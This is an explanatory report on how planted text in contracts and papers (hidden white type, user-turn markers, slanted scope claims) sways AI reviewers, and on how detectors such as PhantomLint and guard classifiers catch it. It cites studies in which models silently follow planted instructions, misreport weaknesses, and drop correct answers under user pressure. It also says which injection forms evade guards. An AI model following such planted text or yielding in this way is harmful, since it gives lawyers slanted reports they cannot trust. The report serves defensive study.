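Anthropic has reported some of the strongest results. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against its Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios when two protective layers were on. One layer scans incoming data for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7 percent. Part of the protection therefore came from inspecting the input, as Lee and Wood recommend.

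This approach has a practical advantage over the others, because an improved model or import process protects every user without requiring lawyers to change their habits. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, thinks training has made these attacks much harder to carry out. But he adds that 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail, and he advises against systems in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

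OpenAI itself admits that filters placed between a model and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting them becomes as hard as spotting a lie. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05 percent for attacks that arrived directly through chat, but higher rates for those that came through tools and external content, a category that includes a counterparty's contract.

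For the buyer's lawyer, the outcome depends on the product. A tool that reads only a picture of page 31 should never process the white text. One that reads the text layer passes the hidden instruction to the model, which may well ignore it. If the model follows it, the lawyer gets a bad report. OpenAI's controls on outgoing data will not prevent this, because the tool sends nothing to an outsider.

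### Narrow questions about visible text

The Polish lawyer Robert Nogacki thinks the focus on white text has distracted lawyers from a harder problem. In *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing*, published by Kancelaria Skarbiec, the law firm he runs, he warns about contract language that is visible to anyone and accurate on its face but still biases an AI review. He calls it "contractual steganography", after the practice of concealing one message inside another. An example is a sentence that describes a liability cap as a balanced allocation of risk between sophisticated parties.

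Nogacki thinks such a sentence works because an experienced lawyer skims it as boilerplate, while a model processes every word and may treat the description as a fact about the deal. The lawyer skims it because every drafter thinks their own terms are reasonable.

If he is right, the other safeguards all miss descriptions that influence the model. An inspection for hidden text finds nothing, because the descriptions are in plain view. A lawyer doing a general read-through passes over the sentences that influenced the model. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document doesn't help, because a description isn't an instruction. A vendor can't simply filter out such language, because it is often true and contracts are full of it.

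Nogacki would therefore ask the model to list every event in which the buyer would not recover the price under one named clause. The lawyer can then compare the list with the clause. Asking the model to assess the risks of an agreement tends to produce a general impression, which favourable wording can easily shift. Nogacki also advises lawyers to read the clauses that the model rated most highly and those that are longer than they need to be.

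He also proposes that both sides agree on a stripped version of the contract, containing only definitions, rights, obligations, caps and deadlines. Each side's AI would review both that version and the full one, and the lawyers would look at where the two assessments differed. He accepts that they could also differ because the stripped version left out something important, so a lawyer has to prepare it. That makes the proposal expensive, and it also needs the cooperation of the party most likely to have planted hidden instructions.

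Nogacki describes the effect of visible, slanted language in contracts as a hypothesis that nobody has tested in a controlled experiment, and he supports it with studies of other tasks. The contract benchmark by Heimann and colleagues now offers some more direct evidence, because it includes text that can stand in plain view. Nogacki has withdrawn an earlier claim that firms using Gemini would receive more favorable reviews than firms using Claude. He expects slanted wording to change the review of borderline clauses, but doesn't think it can make a grossly unfair one seem acceptable.

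Like the software companies, the law firms sell related services. Jones Walker ends its article by inviting readers to contact its AI team, and Skarbiec uses its article to advertise help with the EU's AI Act. Both firms benefit when clients worry about AI, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

A model has little room to slant its answer when asked for the maximum number of months' fees the supplier must pay under the clause on page 31. The answer is one, the playbook figure is twelve, and the lawyer can check the clause in seconds. The original cap is a poor target for slanted wording because one month is so far from twelve. A playbook position requiring "reasonable" exclusions from liability would leave much more to judgment.

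Narrow questions require the lawyer to know what to ask, a weakness Nogacki does not dwell on. A playbook supplies questions about liability caps, but perhaps none about an unusual exclusivity duty in an annex. A correct answer about one clause can also mislead. If a definition on page 3 excludes most of what the buyer pays from "fees", a cap of one month's fees is even lower than it appears.

### The factual disputes

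Much of the disagreement comes down to facts about models, software and lawyers.

The software companies' case depends most on whether models obey planted text. The companies report low failure rates, while David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that the problem will ever be fully cured. They may be talking about different failures. Tests of browser agents typically count harmful actions, but a contract review does harm through what it reports, and McCauley and colleagues found models much worse at resisting instructions to misreport. Nogacki's slanted descriptions contain no instructions, so a model could refuse every planted instruction and still give a skewed assessment.

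People also disagree about whether screening works. For hidden text, they disagree mainly about engineering, such as whether OCR really removes white text. Visible text is harder to screen. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça sees a role for software that analyses meaning, whereas OpenAI doubts that classifiers can recognise a well-developed attack. If honest contracts use the same phrases as manipulative ones, a detector sensitive enough to catch the manipulation could wrongly flag so many clean documents that lawyers stop reading its warnings.

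Verification depends on a lawyer being able to notice omissions. Bush and Gray warn that a compromised summary may look accurate, and Lee and Wood think a lawyer cannot tell from the output whose instructions the model followed. But a lawyer can notice that a report on a supply contract never mentions liability without knowing this. The council recommends that reports use fixed fields and cite the supporting page, which would leave a visible gap where an entry is missing. A softened judgment would be harder to spot, because the field would be filled in and the page reference correct.

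Finally, a second opinion may not be independent of the first. Nogacki suggests using several models so that their disagreements show which clauses need a human. The protocol Acre endorsed has a single model reread its own output as if it were an outside auditor. Suppose each of two models has a 30 percent chance of omitting the liability cap. If their errors are independent, both will omit it 9 percent of the time. If the same planted sentence misleads both models on the same occasions, both will omit the cap 30 percent of the time, and their agreement will make the lawyer more confident in a report that is wrong. A second lawyer may not be fully independent either, if both lawyers skim the same boilerplate.

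## How far planted text changes what models report

Whether planted text changes a review is a separate question from whether anything notices the text. A model can notice the text and ignore it, or follow it without mentioning it. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, a technical report from the Wharton School, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had models grade papers about 40,000 times, with and without a planted order to award full marks. The leading models they tested mostly ignored the order, but mentioned it in only 1.4 percent of trials. If the buyer's lawyer uses a tool that resists the white text on page 31, the lawyer will probably get a sound report, but no warning of what the supplier tried.

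### Open commands and quieter requests

The closest studies of how planted text changes a model's output come from peer review, where a reviewer uploads a scientific manuscript and asks the model for its strengths, weaknesses and a rating. The reviewer is in much the same position as the buyer's lawyer, because the author controls the file and gains from a favourable report.

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tested five commands that real authors had hidden in their manuscripts. Any effect on GPT-4o's ratings was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.83). GPT-4o could read this kind of hidden text. In an early trial, it confirmed when asked that a paper contained a hidden instruction, even though the instruction had little effect on its review.

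The team then wrote subtler requests. One was worded as a user's preference that the paper be accepted with top scores, and another told the model it was a reviewer who wanted to accept the paper. They hid each request in tiny white type on the first page of 26 papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had rejected. Four working researchers supplied the review prompts they would use if short of time. The team entered everything by hand in ordinary chat windows and repeated each combination ten times. They also ran smaller tests on two other models. The table shows the average ratings out of ten.

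| Model | Papers | No planted text | Planted preference | Planted role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | 9.79 | 9.01 |
| o3 | 2 | 6.40 | 9.39 | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | 7.78 | 8.19 |

Both requests raised the ratings of all three models, and with the preference, GPT-4o gave a perfect ten in 80 percent of its reviews. But even without planted text, GPT-4o gave the 26 papers an average of almost eight out of ten, although human reviewers had rejected all of them. Much of the increase was therefore from good to excellent, and the averages don't show how many papers would have moved from rejection to acceptance.

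In his article for Kancelaria Skarbiec, Nogacki concludes from these results that the grammar of planted text matters. He thinks a planted command fails because it conflicts with the user's request, while a planted preference succeeds because it is compatible with that request. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grammar. The planted requests that succeeded also began with a marker of the kind chat software uses to open the user's turn, and the commands from real manuscripts did not.

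The marker made a large difference in a related test, in which Collu and colleagues planted a request for the model to replace certain letters in its review with look-alikes from a different alphabet. The request worked 90 percent of the time on one paper and 95 percent on another with the marker, but only zero and 5 percent without it. They did not run this comparison on the requests that raised ratings, so their results don't show how much of that increase came from the marker. The marker's effect is consistent with the finding by Ye and colleagues that models internally represent text resembling a user's request as if it were one.

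This matters for contracts because a supplier can hide a marker in white type but could hardly print one openly in a clause. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hidden text than about visible slanted wording.

### Why a warning failed

In February 2026 Collu's team repeated the experiment on GPT-5.2. As a defence, they added a sentence to the review prompts telling the model not to follow any instruction it found in the PDF. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, the planted text still raised the average rating from 7.30 to 9.82, at least as much as without the warning.

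Nogacki's explanation is that a preference is not an instruction, so a ban on instructions doesn't cover it. But the planted text also included an explicit request for the highest scores, which is an instruction in the ordinary sense. If the repeat kept the marker, a simpler explanation is that the model may have treated the planted text as the reviewer's own words, so a warning about the PDF would not apply to it.

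One warning failed, but the one that Gros and Gleave tested on a marking task worked well. Warnings can therefore help, but a lawyer can't assume that one will work just because it sounds sensible.

The planted requests did fail when the reviewer asked for a negative review. A buyer's lawyer can easily do something similar by asking for every term that is worse for the buyer than the playbook allows. This might protect the review of the liability cap, but nobody has tested it on contracts. A model told to find fault may also report problems that don't exist.

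### The same model with cruder text

GPT-5.2 did much better in the Wharton experiment. Wanjura and colleagues had each model grade 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers, awarding zero, one or two points on each of five criteria. The planted text was either a one-sentence command or a long paragraph claiming absolute authority over all other instructions, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper.

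Across the three leading models, scores rose by about 2.6 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed no increase large enough to matter in practice. Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose by more than 10 points when the long paragraph was at the beginning or middle of a research paper, but the paragraph had no effect at the end. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, gave scores nearly 20 points higher on average. A vendor that uses a small model to save money could therefore take on a risk that its customers don't see.

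GPT-5.2 resisted open commands in one experiment but followed a subtler request in the other. The difference in planted text is the most likely reason, but the scoring also differed. Scoring five criteria at two points each may leave less room for a general impression than giving a single rating out of ten. If so, a playbook with specific positions should also help protect a contract review from planted text.

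Two other studies found that crude commands can work. In one of them, *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) examined 1,000 reviews of ICLR papers written by a wide range of models and found that very simple planted text raised acceptance rates to as high as 100 percent. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95 percent of the time even without planted text, so it could raise their rates only slightly.

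For *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, Torrielli (2025) uploaded 100 papers with hidden instructions in them to ChatGPT and Gemini through their ordinary websites. The models followed the instructions 78 percent of the time. Some instructions demanded a positive review and others told the model to refuse to review the paper, so the 78 percent does not measure how often reviews were slanted. A refusal is far less dangerous to a lawyer than a slanted report, because the lawyer can see that something has gone wrong.

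### Omissions and false statements

A rating is an overall judgment, whereas a contract report consists mostly of specific points. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied reviews that are closer to a contract report. They had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers and fill in separate fields for strengths, weaknesses and a rating. In the prompt, they told the model to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths and gave it a sample paper for each possible rating as a fixed standard.

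General planted commands raised the ratings slightly and left the strengths and weaknesses largely unchanged. Instructions aimed at one field substantially changed both the ratings and the weaknesses.

That is probably the most worrying of the peer-review results for a lawyer, because a list of a paper's weaknesses resembles a list of a contract's problems. The white text in the supply contract is also targeted, since it concerns one clause and asks for one judgment, and it may work better than a request for a favourable review of the whole agreement. But GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a larger one may be less affected.

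Planted text can also add false statements. In another test, Collu and colleagues asked the model to mention a mathematical theorem that had nothing to do with the paper. GPT-4o did so in 35 percent of its reviews overall, but the rate was 3 percent for a paper with no theory and 80 percent for a heavily theoretical one. o3, which they tested on two papers, mentioned the theorem in 99 percent of its reviews.

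The researchers infer that a model is more likely to repeat a false statement that fits the document. If this holds for contracts, a model would be more likely to repeat a reference to an invented side letter when the supply agreement already refers to several side letters. A lawyer would also be least surprised to read about another one in such an agreement.

The theorem also appeared in summaries by ChatPDF, a commercial service that automatically summarises any PDF a user uploads. ChatPDF runs on OpenAI's models but extracts the text with its own software, so the researchers tested whether this would keep the theorem out. The theorem still appeared in five of six responses. The test was very small, but it involved a finished product and a task that lawyers give to AI every day.

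### Wording that contains no instruction

Nearly all of these experiments used instructions, which may be the less common kind of planted text. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. In about 1 percent of them, applicants had planted hidden text, and more than 90 percent of that text consisted of material such as lists of skills and invented experience rather than instructions.

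Zhang and colleagues measured how common the practice was, but not whether it got anyone an interview. Some of the hidden skill lists were probably meant for keyword-matching software rather than a language model. Still, the applicants gave the software favourable material and left it to draw the conclusion, as a supplier does with a slanted description of a liability cap.

*AFL-Law* (Malhotra and Dawar, 2026) tested how much such material affects legal judgments. Models first gave verdicts on neutral versions of 100 cases from India's Supreme Court. They then judged versions that either included a legally irrelevant expert opinion or presented the case in terms that favoured one side. The expert opinion changed 37 percent of Grok 4-3's verdicts and 33 percent of Llama 4's. Framing that favoured one side had a larger effect, changing 71 percent of GPT-5.4's verdicts at the lower of two reasoning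 settings, 76 percent at the higher one, and all of the verdicts from another version of Grok.

These effects are large, but the task differs considerably from contract review. A verdict has two possible outcomes, so a small shift in a close case can reverse the answer. Some verdicts might also change if the model judged the same case twice. The framing altered how the case itself was presented, which is a stronger influence than one flattering sentence in a 40-page contract. The models also had no playbook listing the answers their client would accept.

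Nogacki also suggests, from the GPT-5.4 figures and o3's results on peer review, that models may become easier to steer when they reason for longer, but he calls these single data points. The rise from 71 to 76 percent, or five cases in a hundred, is too small to establish a trend. In the Wharton experiment, GPT-5.2 resisted planted commands both with and without reasoning.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) is closer to contract review in one respect, because the misleading material was in the text given to the model. Models working on legal questions tended to rely on false information that looked authoritative, even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training, and larger models did this more. A scope claim in a contract could mislead a model even more easily, because training may help the model detect a wrong citation but gives it no information about whether the two sides'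 lawyers have settled the liability terms.

Nogacki expects slanted wording to affect mainly borderline clauses. He bases this on a study, described in his Kancelaria Skarbiec article, in which Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues added a fake reference to the weaker of two answers and asked models to choose between them. The reference changed GPT-4's choice in 4 to 9 percent of cases when one answer was clearly better, and in 40 percent when the answers were of similar quality.

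The result is only weak evidence of how current models would treat a borderline contract term, because GPT-4 is an old model and the answers were not contract clauses.

### Pressure from the lawyer

The person asking the questions can also persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. In *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, Devadiga and Lakshman (2026) asked models 180 legal questions, including some about contract clauses. When a model answered correctly, they applied rhetorical pressure with no legal basis, and the models abandoned the answer in 62.1 percent of cases. On questions with four choices, the models switched 49.6 percent of the time to the specific wrong answer the researchers had suggested. The model that best resisted people claiming to be attorneys still changed its answer on 70.7 percent of questions when the user simply disagreed.

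This experiment includes contract clauses, but the pressure came from the user, and developers train models to give the user's messages more weight than text in a document. The pressure also came after the model had answered, whereas planted text is there from the start. So the 62.1 percent figure can't be used to estimate what a supplier could achieve with planted text.

Planted text can also affect the review indirectly, through the lawyer. Suppose the model's report correctly flags the one-month cap. The lawyer, who has read a sentence in the contract calling the cap standard, replies that it is surely normal in the industry. The model may then withdraw its correct finding, even though the same sentence did not change that finding when the model read the contract.

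The wording of the lawyer's initial request also affects what a model reports. *FramingQA* (2026) tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters on questions in law, medicine and finance. Their average accuracy was moderate, but their consistency was close to zero, meaning that a model could answer a question correctly and then fail when the same question was worded with a different slant. The study simplified the legal tasks, for instance by ignoring the exceptions to the hearsay rule, and asked for direct answers without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models that reason first may be more consistent. Even so, a lawyer begins to slant the review by asking a model to confirm that a clause is acceptable.

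### What the developers' figures measure

Developers publish their own tests of new models in documents called system cards, and the results for planted instructions are mostly encouraging. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the best result yet on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6, as TechRepublic reports them, put the average success rate of planted instructions at 3.77 percent for the Sol version, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna. Those tests cover instructions that reach a model through tools, and such instructions can arrive in uploaded files as well as emails and web pages.

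TechRepublic adds that these percentages measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in ordinary use. Results can vary greatly with the environment. VentureBeat reported figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

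A supplier usually sends a contract to a given buyer only a few times, so the figure for a single attempt better reflects its situation. But a supplier who subscribes to the same review tool could privately test hundreds of wordings and send the buyer only the best one.

The bigger difficulty is what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 both group tests of planted instructions under "agentic safety", together with tests on malicious coding, malicious computer use and influence operations. These categories concern models that act on a user's behalf, where the typical danger is a harmful action, such as sending a private file to a stranger.

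A harmful action is comparatively easy to define and stop. Testers can check whether a file left the system, and controls like OpenAI's can block the transfer even when planted text has misled the model.

Software that blocks dangerous actions won't stop a hidden instruction from slanting a contract report, because the tool only reads the contract and writes a report, as the lawyer asked. To detect the slant, a tester would have to compare the report with one on a clean copy of the contract and decide whether the differences matter. A simple count of successful attacks might miss a liability cap whose rating changed from "high-risk" to "minor", even though that change could be enough to keep a busy lawyer from reading the clause.

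Tests by McCauley and colleagues suggest that models are worse at resisting requests to misreport than requests to act. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for those models, notes that resistance to planted instructions had improved, but describes a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, which was too ready to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. The model also can't verify a sentence stating that both legal teams have approved the cap, though that sentence doesn't claim to give it permission to do anything.

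OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The caution is about OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, but it applies equally to a contract tool whose vendor relies on results from browsing or coding.

### The untested case

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether planted text changes the output of a commercial contract-review tool. Nogacki acknowledges that the effect of visible wording in contracts is also untested. The contract benchmark by Heimann and colleagues tests whether models can detect planted text, not whether it changes their output. ChatPDF is a commercial product, but the researchers gave it scientific papers, not contracts.

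The existing experiments therefore don't give a probability that the buyer's report will omit the liability cap. The white text targets a single clause and asks for a milder judgment rather than an absurd one, which favours the supplier. But the playbook states a figure, and one month is far from twelve, which favours the buyer.

The product built around a model could make planted text more or less likely to change the model's report. Two vendors could use the same model and quote the same robustness figure from its system card, but produce different reports about page 31 because their tools extract the text and build the prompt differently.

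## Finding planted text before the model reads the document

A lawyer who can't predict how a product will respond to planted text can try to keep it from the model by screening the document, which means inspecting it for hidden text or planted instructions before the model reads it. Software can find hidden text by comparing the text stored in the file with the text visible on the page, without understanding either. This comparison can't find planted instructions in ordinary black type, because they appear in both places. Software has to identify those by their meaning, which is much harder.

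### Comparing the text layer with the page

The simplest check requires only a PDF reader. If the lawyer selects all the text on page 31, the highlighting will also cover the white line beneath the liability cap. Pasting the selection into a plain text editor removes the colour and makes the line readable. The check is quick for a letter but tedious for 40 pages, and it misses anything the PDF reader leaves out of the selection, such as metadata.

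A script can check a document's formatting and flag text that is tiny, transparent or the same colour as its background. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça also wants court software to record whether text is rotated or overlaps other objects. But the script needs a separate rule for each hiding method, and legitimate documents break some of these rules. White text is normal in a dark table heading, for example, so the script has to work out what is behind the letters. Text in a font that draws every character as a blank would pass these checks because its colour and size are normal.

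Comparison by OCR avoids these difficulties. The software takes a picture of the page, recognises the words in it and compares them with the text layer. Words that are in the file but not in the picture are probably hidden, whatever the method. PhantomLint, the open-source tool that Murray built, works in four steps:

1. It takes a block of text from the file and measures how closely each part resembles ten sample phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions or to approve a paper. If nothing comes close, it moves on to the next block.
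2. It finds the smallest area of the page that contains the suspicious block and makes a picture of that area.
3. It runs OCR on the picture and lists the words that are in the text layer but missing from the OCR result.
4. It reports hidden text only where the missing words overlap with the suspicious ones.

The picture has to be small because the same words may appear visibly elsewhere on the page. If an article on AI security quoted a planted instruction in its second paragraph and hid the same words in its footer, OCR of the whole page would find the visible copy, so the software would not detect the hidden one.

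Before the comparison, PhantomLint also switches on every layer and enlarges the page boundaries, so that it includes text on hidden layers or outside the original boundaries. It blurs faint areas because Murray found that OCR could read text in a shade of white almost identical to the page. Murray's finding weakens Thomson Reuters' claim that OCR captures only what a human eye can see.

### PhantomLint's error rates

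Murray made 26 test documents that hid instructions in different ways, and PhantomLint found the instruction in every one. He also ran it on all 3,257 papers accepted in 2025 by ICML, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, for a false positive rate (the share of clean documents flagged) of 0.092 percent. In two of the papers, the OCR had misread non-English letters. The third contained a long passage deliberately set in very small type.

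The last test used 119 real documents that contained instructions to AI systems, hidden in 113 of them and visible in six. PhantomLint found hidden text in all 113 and flagged none of the other six. Most of the 113 were CVs (65) or research papers (42), and none was a contract.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Murray found many of the documents by searching Google for common planted phrases, and PhantomLint looks for similar phrases in its first step. Instructions with unusual wording would be hard to find with such a search and might also get past the tool. PhantomLint found no hidden instructions in the conference papers, although Murray chose them because the organisers had reported such instructions in accepted papers. The papers' authors may have removed the instructions before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

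PhantomLint's main weakness for contracts is its reliance on sample phrases. The white text in the supply contract is addressed to AI reviewers, so it probably resembles one of the samples. But a hidden sentence describing the cap as a balanced allocation of risk would not resemble any of them, so PhantomLint would never compare it with the page. A firm could drop the phrase filter and compare every word, but then every OCR mistake would look like hidden text, as would the stray spaces that PDF extraction leaves inside words. Those spaces are very common in contracts.

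Screening also takes time and can miss text in Word files. PhantomLint took about 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, so 10,000 documents of similar length would take one such machine nearly eight days. Word files must first be converted to PDF, which can drop comments, tracked changes or text formatted as hidden. If the reviewing tool then opens the original Word file, the model may read text that was never screened.

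### Guards and visible text

Developers often use a guard, a small classifier trained to flag planted instructions, to screen documents before another system analyses them. A benchmark published by Heimann and colleagues in November 2026 was the first to report a false positive rate for any guard on legal contracts. They tested eleven open-weights guards, which developers can run on their own computers. Three were from Meta's Prompt Guard series.

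The researchers used 683 confidential commercial contracts from Ivo's own review service, nearly half of them software subscriptions, and 510 public contracts from CUAD, a collection of agreements that companies filed with the US securities regulator. Most guards can read only about 512 tokens at once, so the researchers split the contracts into chunks of that size. They counted a contract as flagged if any chunk scored above 0.5, the vendors' default threshold.

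This rule turns a small error rate per chunk into a much larger one per contract. If a guard wrongly flagged 1 percent of chunks, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 12 percent of contracts with 13 chunks, the median length. The 40-page supply contract, at 60,000 tokens, would fill about 117 chunks and have a 69 percent chance of a false alarm. Parties who write long contracts could therefore get more warnings for reasons unrelated to risk.

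To measure detection, the researchers wrote fourteen inserts and added each to 60 contracts from each collection. Nine directed an AI reviewer to report, omit or cite something. Three were scope claims, which contain no instruction. The last two were harmless: an ordinary clause about sending notices, and the request that AI reviewers include the agreement's effective date. Most inserts concerned whether the contract promised measurable service levels, such as guaranteed uptime.

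The table gives the main results. The two right-hand columns show results on Ivo's contracts as paired AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | False positives, Ivo contracts | False positives, CUAD | Paired AUC, planted instructions | Paired AUC, harmless inserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100% | 0.681 | 0.354 |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100% | 0.828 | 0.717 |
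| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | 0.476 | 0.442 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.369 | 0.358 |
| Prompt Guard 1 (86M) | 17.42% | 6.08% | 0.702 | 0.546 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 | 0.833 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 | 0.533 |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 0.648 | 0.442 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.729 | 0.625 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.504 | 0.500 |
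| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0% | 0% | 0.513 | 0.550 |
| Five-pattern text search | 0.29% | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.982 | 0.696 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 0.642 |

Two guards flagged every CUAD contract, so they are useless as filters. The smallest Prompt Guard flagged no clean contracts, but only because it flags almost nothing.

No guard beat the text search on either catches or false alarms without doing worse on the other. The search looks for five stock phrases that order the reader to disregard, forget or override earlier instructions. It caught 22.2 percent of the planted instructions, which equals two of the nine kinds, and the two kinds that are open commands both contain the best known of those phrases.

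### What paired AUC measures

AUC (area under the curve) usually means the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen document with planted text higher than a randomly chosen clean one. This measure doesn't work well for contracts because some score high even without planted text. When ProtectAI v2 was run on Ivo's contracts, differences between the contracts explained 97.6 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between the planted texts explained essentially none.

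Heimann and colleagues therefore compared each altered contract with its own original. Suppose a guard scores one contract 0.90 before the planted text goes in and 0.92 afterwards, and scores another 0.10 before and 0.30 afterwards. Paired AUC counts both responses as correct because each score rose, even though the second contract's altered version (0.30) scores far below the first contract's original (0.90). Paired AUC doesn't measure whether a score crossed the warning threshold, so a guard can have a good paired AUC and still give no warning.

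The harmless inserts matter because a guard's score might rise whenever somebody adds a paragraph. Horizon Labs trained its guard on instructions planted in documents, and that guard had the best paired AUC of the eleven guards, 0.898. That score alone would have made it look like a fairly good detector of planted instructions, but it also scored 0.833 on the harmless inserts, so it was mostly detecting that someone had edited the contract.

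### Why the guards miss contract language

The researchers tested what the guards respond to using 504 sentences that varied an instruction's purpose separately from its wording. For one version of Prompt Guard, beginning a sentence with a stock order to ignore previous instructions raised the average score from 0.04 to 0.94, while asking for something harmful instead of something harmless made almost no difference. Seven of the eleven guards also gave a lower score when the sentence named an AI system as its reader than when it used "you", although an instruction to an AI system ought to be more suspicious in a contract.

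PIGuard flagged 60.7 percent of the sentences that directed a reviewer to omit something, but at most 21.4 percent of those with any other harmful purpose. It may have been recognising familiar phrases. When another model, GPT-6 Astra Light, wrote new planted instructions without seeing the originals, PIGuard's detection rate fell sharply.

Surrounding text can also hide an instruction from a guard. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four most command-like inserts when given them on their own, but only 2 percent of the contracts that contained them. The guards missed most instructions written as contract clauses, even in isolation.

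A guard's results on one legal question are a poor guide to its results on another. When the researchers changed the subject from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's paired AUC rose from 0.369 to 0.765, and deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631. A firm that picks a guard by testing it on liability caps may therefore find that it performs differently on indemnities.

None of the eleven guards reliably detected scope claims. On the confidentiality question, their paired AUCs for these claims were all between 0.45 and 0.63. This is unsurprising, since the vendors trained the guards to detect instructions rather than scope claims.

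### Prompted models and the two-stage detector

Heimann and colleagues also asked two general-purpose Claude models whether the text in each chunk was planted to manipulate an automated reader. They told the models to flag a chunk only if it met both parts of a test, which covered whom an instruction targets and what effect it has. Opus 4.8, the larger model, ranked every altered contract above its original. Haiku 4.5, which is smaller and cheaper, ranked them nearly as well but flagged the harmless request for the effective date about 80 percent of the time.

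The two-stage detector has Haiku read every chunk and Opus reread only the ones that Haiku flags. It caught 90 percent of the planted instructions in Ivo's contracts, with no false alarms on clean contracts or on the harmless request for the effective date. It cost 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone and about 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything. A cheaper option, accepting Haiku's flag only when it was at least 95 percent confident, caught 84.4 percent. But it still flagged the harmless request 65 percent of the time, because Haiku was often highly confident even when it was wrong.

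Both models caught some scope claims, but Haiku caught more than Opus. This is a problem for the two-stage detector, because Opus can overrule Haiku when Haiku is right. Any detector that sees only 512 tokens also can't check a claim against text outside that passage. For example, a sentence may say that a side letter contains the service levels when they are in a schedule 20 pages later.

The benchmark covered only commercial contracts in English. It did not include text hidden by formatting, such as white type, or false statements that give no instruction and make no claim about the scope of the review. Ivo sells contract review, so its researchers had an interest in the outcome, and they knew what the detector had to find because they wrote both the inserts and the detection prompt. They published the inserts and prompts, so others can repeat the CUAD part.

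The inserts also weren't written to fool the detector. A language model used for screening has to read the planted text, so a supplier could write text to mislead both it and the reviewing model. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models. They may do better, but the 90 percent figure doesn't apply to them.

### Screening 10,000 contracts

Suppose a firm screens 10,000 contracts and ten of them contain planted instructions. PIGuard wrongly flags 8.64 percent of clean contracts, so it would raise about 863 false alarms among the other 9,990. On the confidentiality question, it flagged 53.6 percent of documents with planted instructions, so it would catch about five of the ten. The firm would get about 868 warnings, of which roughly one in 170 would be real. Checking them at five minutes each would take a lawyer about 72 hours.

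With 90 percent recall, the two-stage detector would catch nine of the ten. It raised no false alarms among 683 contracts in the test, but its true false positive rate may not be zero. A detector with a rate of 0.44 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of getting the same result. At that rate, the firm would get up to 44 false alarms along with its nine catches.

| Planted contracts in 10,000 | Detector | Catches | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
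|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | PIGuard | 5 | 863 | 0.6% |
| 10 | Two-stage, at 0.44% false positives | 9 | 44 | 17% |
| 100 | PIGuard | 54 | 855 | 6% |
| 100 | Two-stage, at 0.44% false positives | 90 | 44 | 67% |

The comparison gives PIGuard an advantage because its recall comes from the confidentiality question. The two-stage figure comes from the question on service levels, where PIGuard was worse at telling planted text from clean text.

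The limit of 44 false alarms also assumes that all 683 contracts went through the two-stage detector, which is not certain. The rates reported for Haiku alone, 1.67 and 5 percent, match one and three contracts out of 60, but no whole number out of 683 or 510. If only 60 clean contracts were tested, the same calculation would raise the limit to roughly 500 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 5 percent.

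Nobody knows how many contracts contain planted text, and that number matters as much as the detector. Court filings give a very rough idea. Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, reports that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) has found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. The court received almost 500,000 cases in 2025, according to its *Relatório do Presidente* (2025). That would be about one filing with a hidden command for every 12,500 cases. But the figures cover different periods, a case contains many filings, and the 40 are only those the court caught. About 1 percent of the résumés that Zhang and colleagues examined, or one in 100, contained hidden text.

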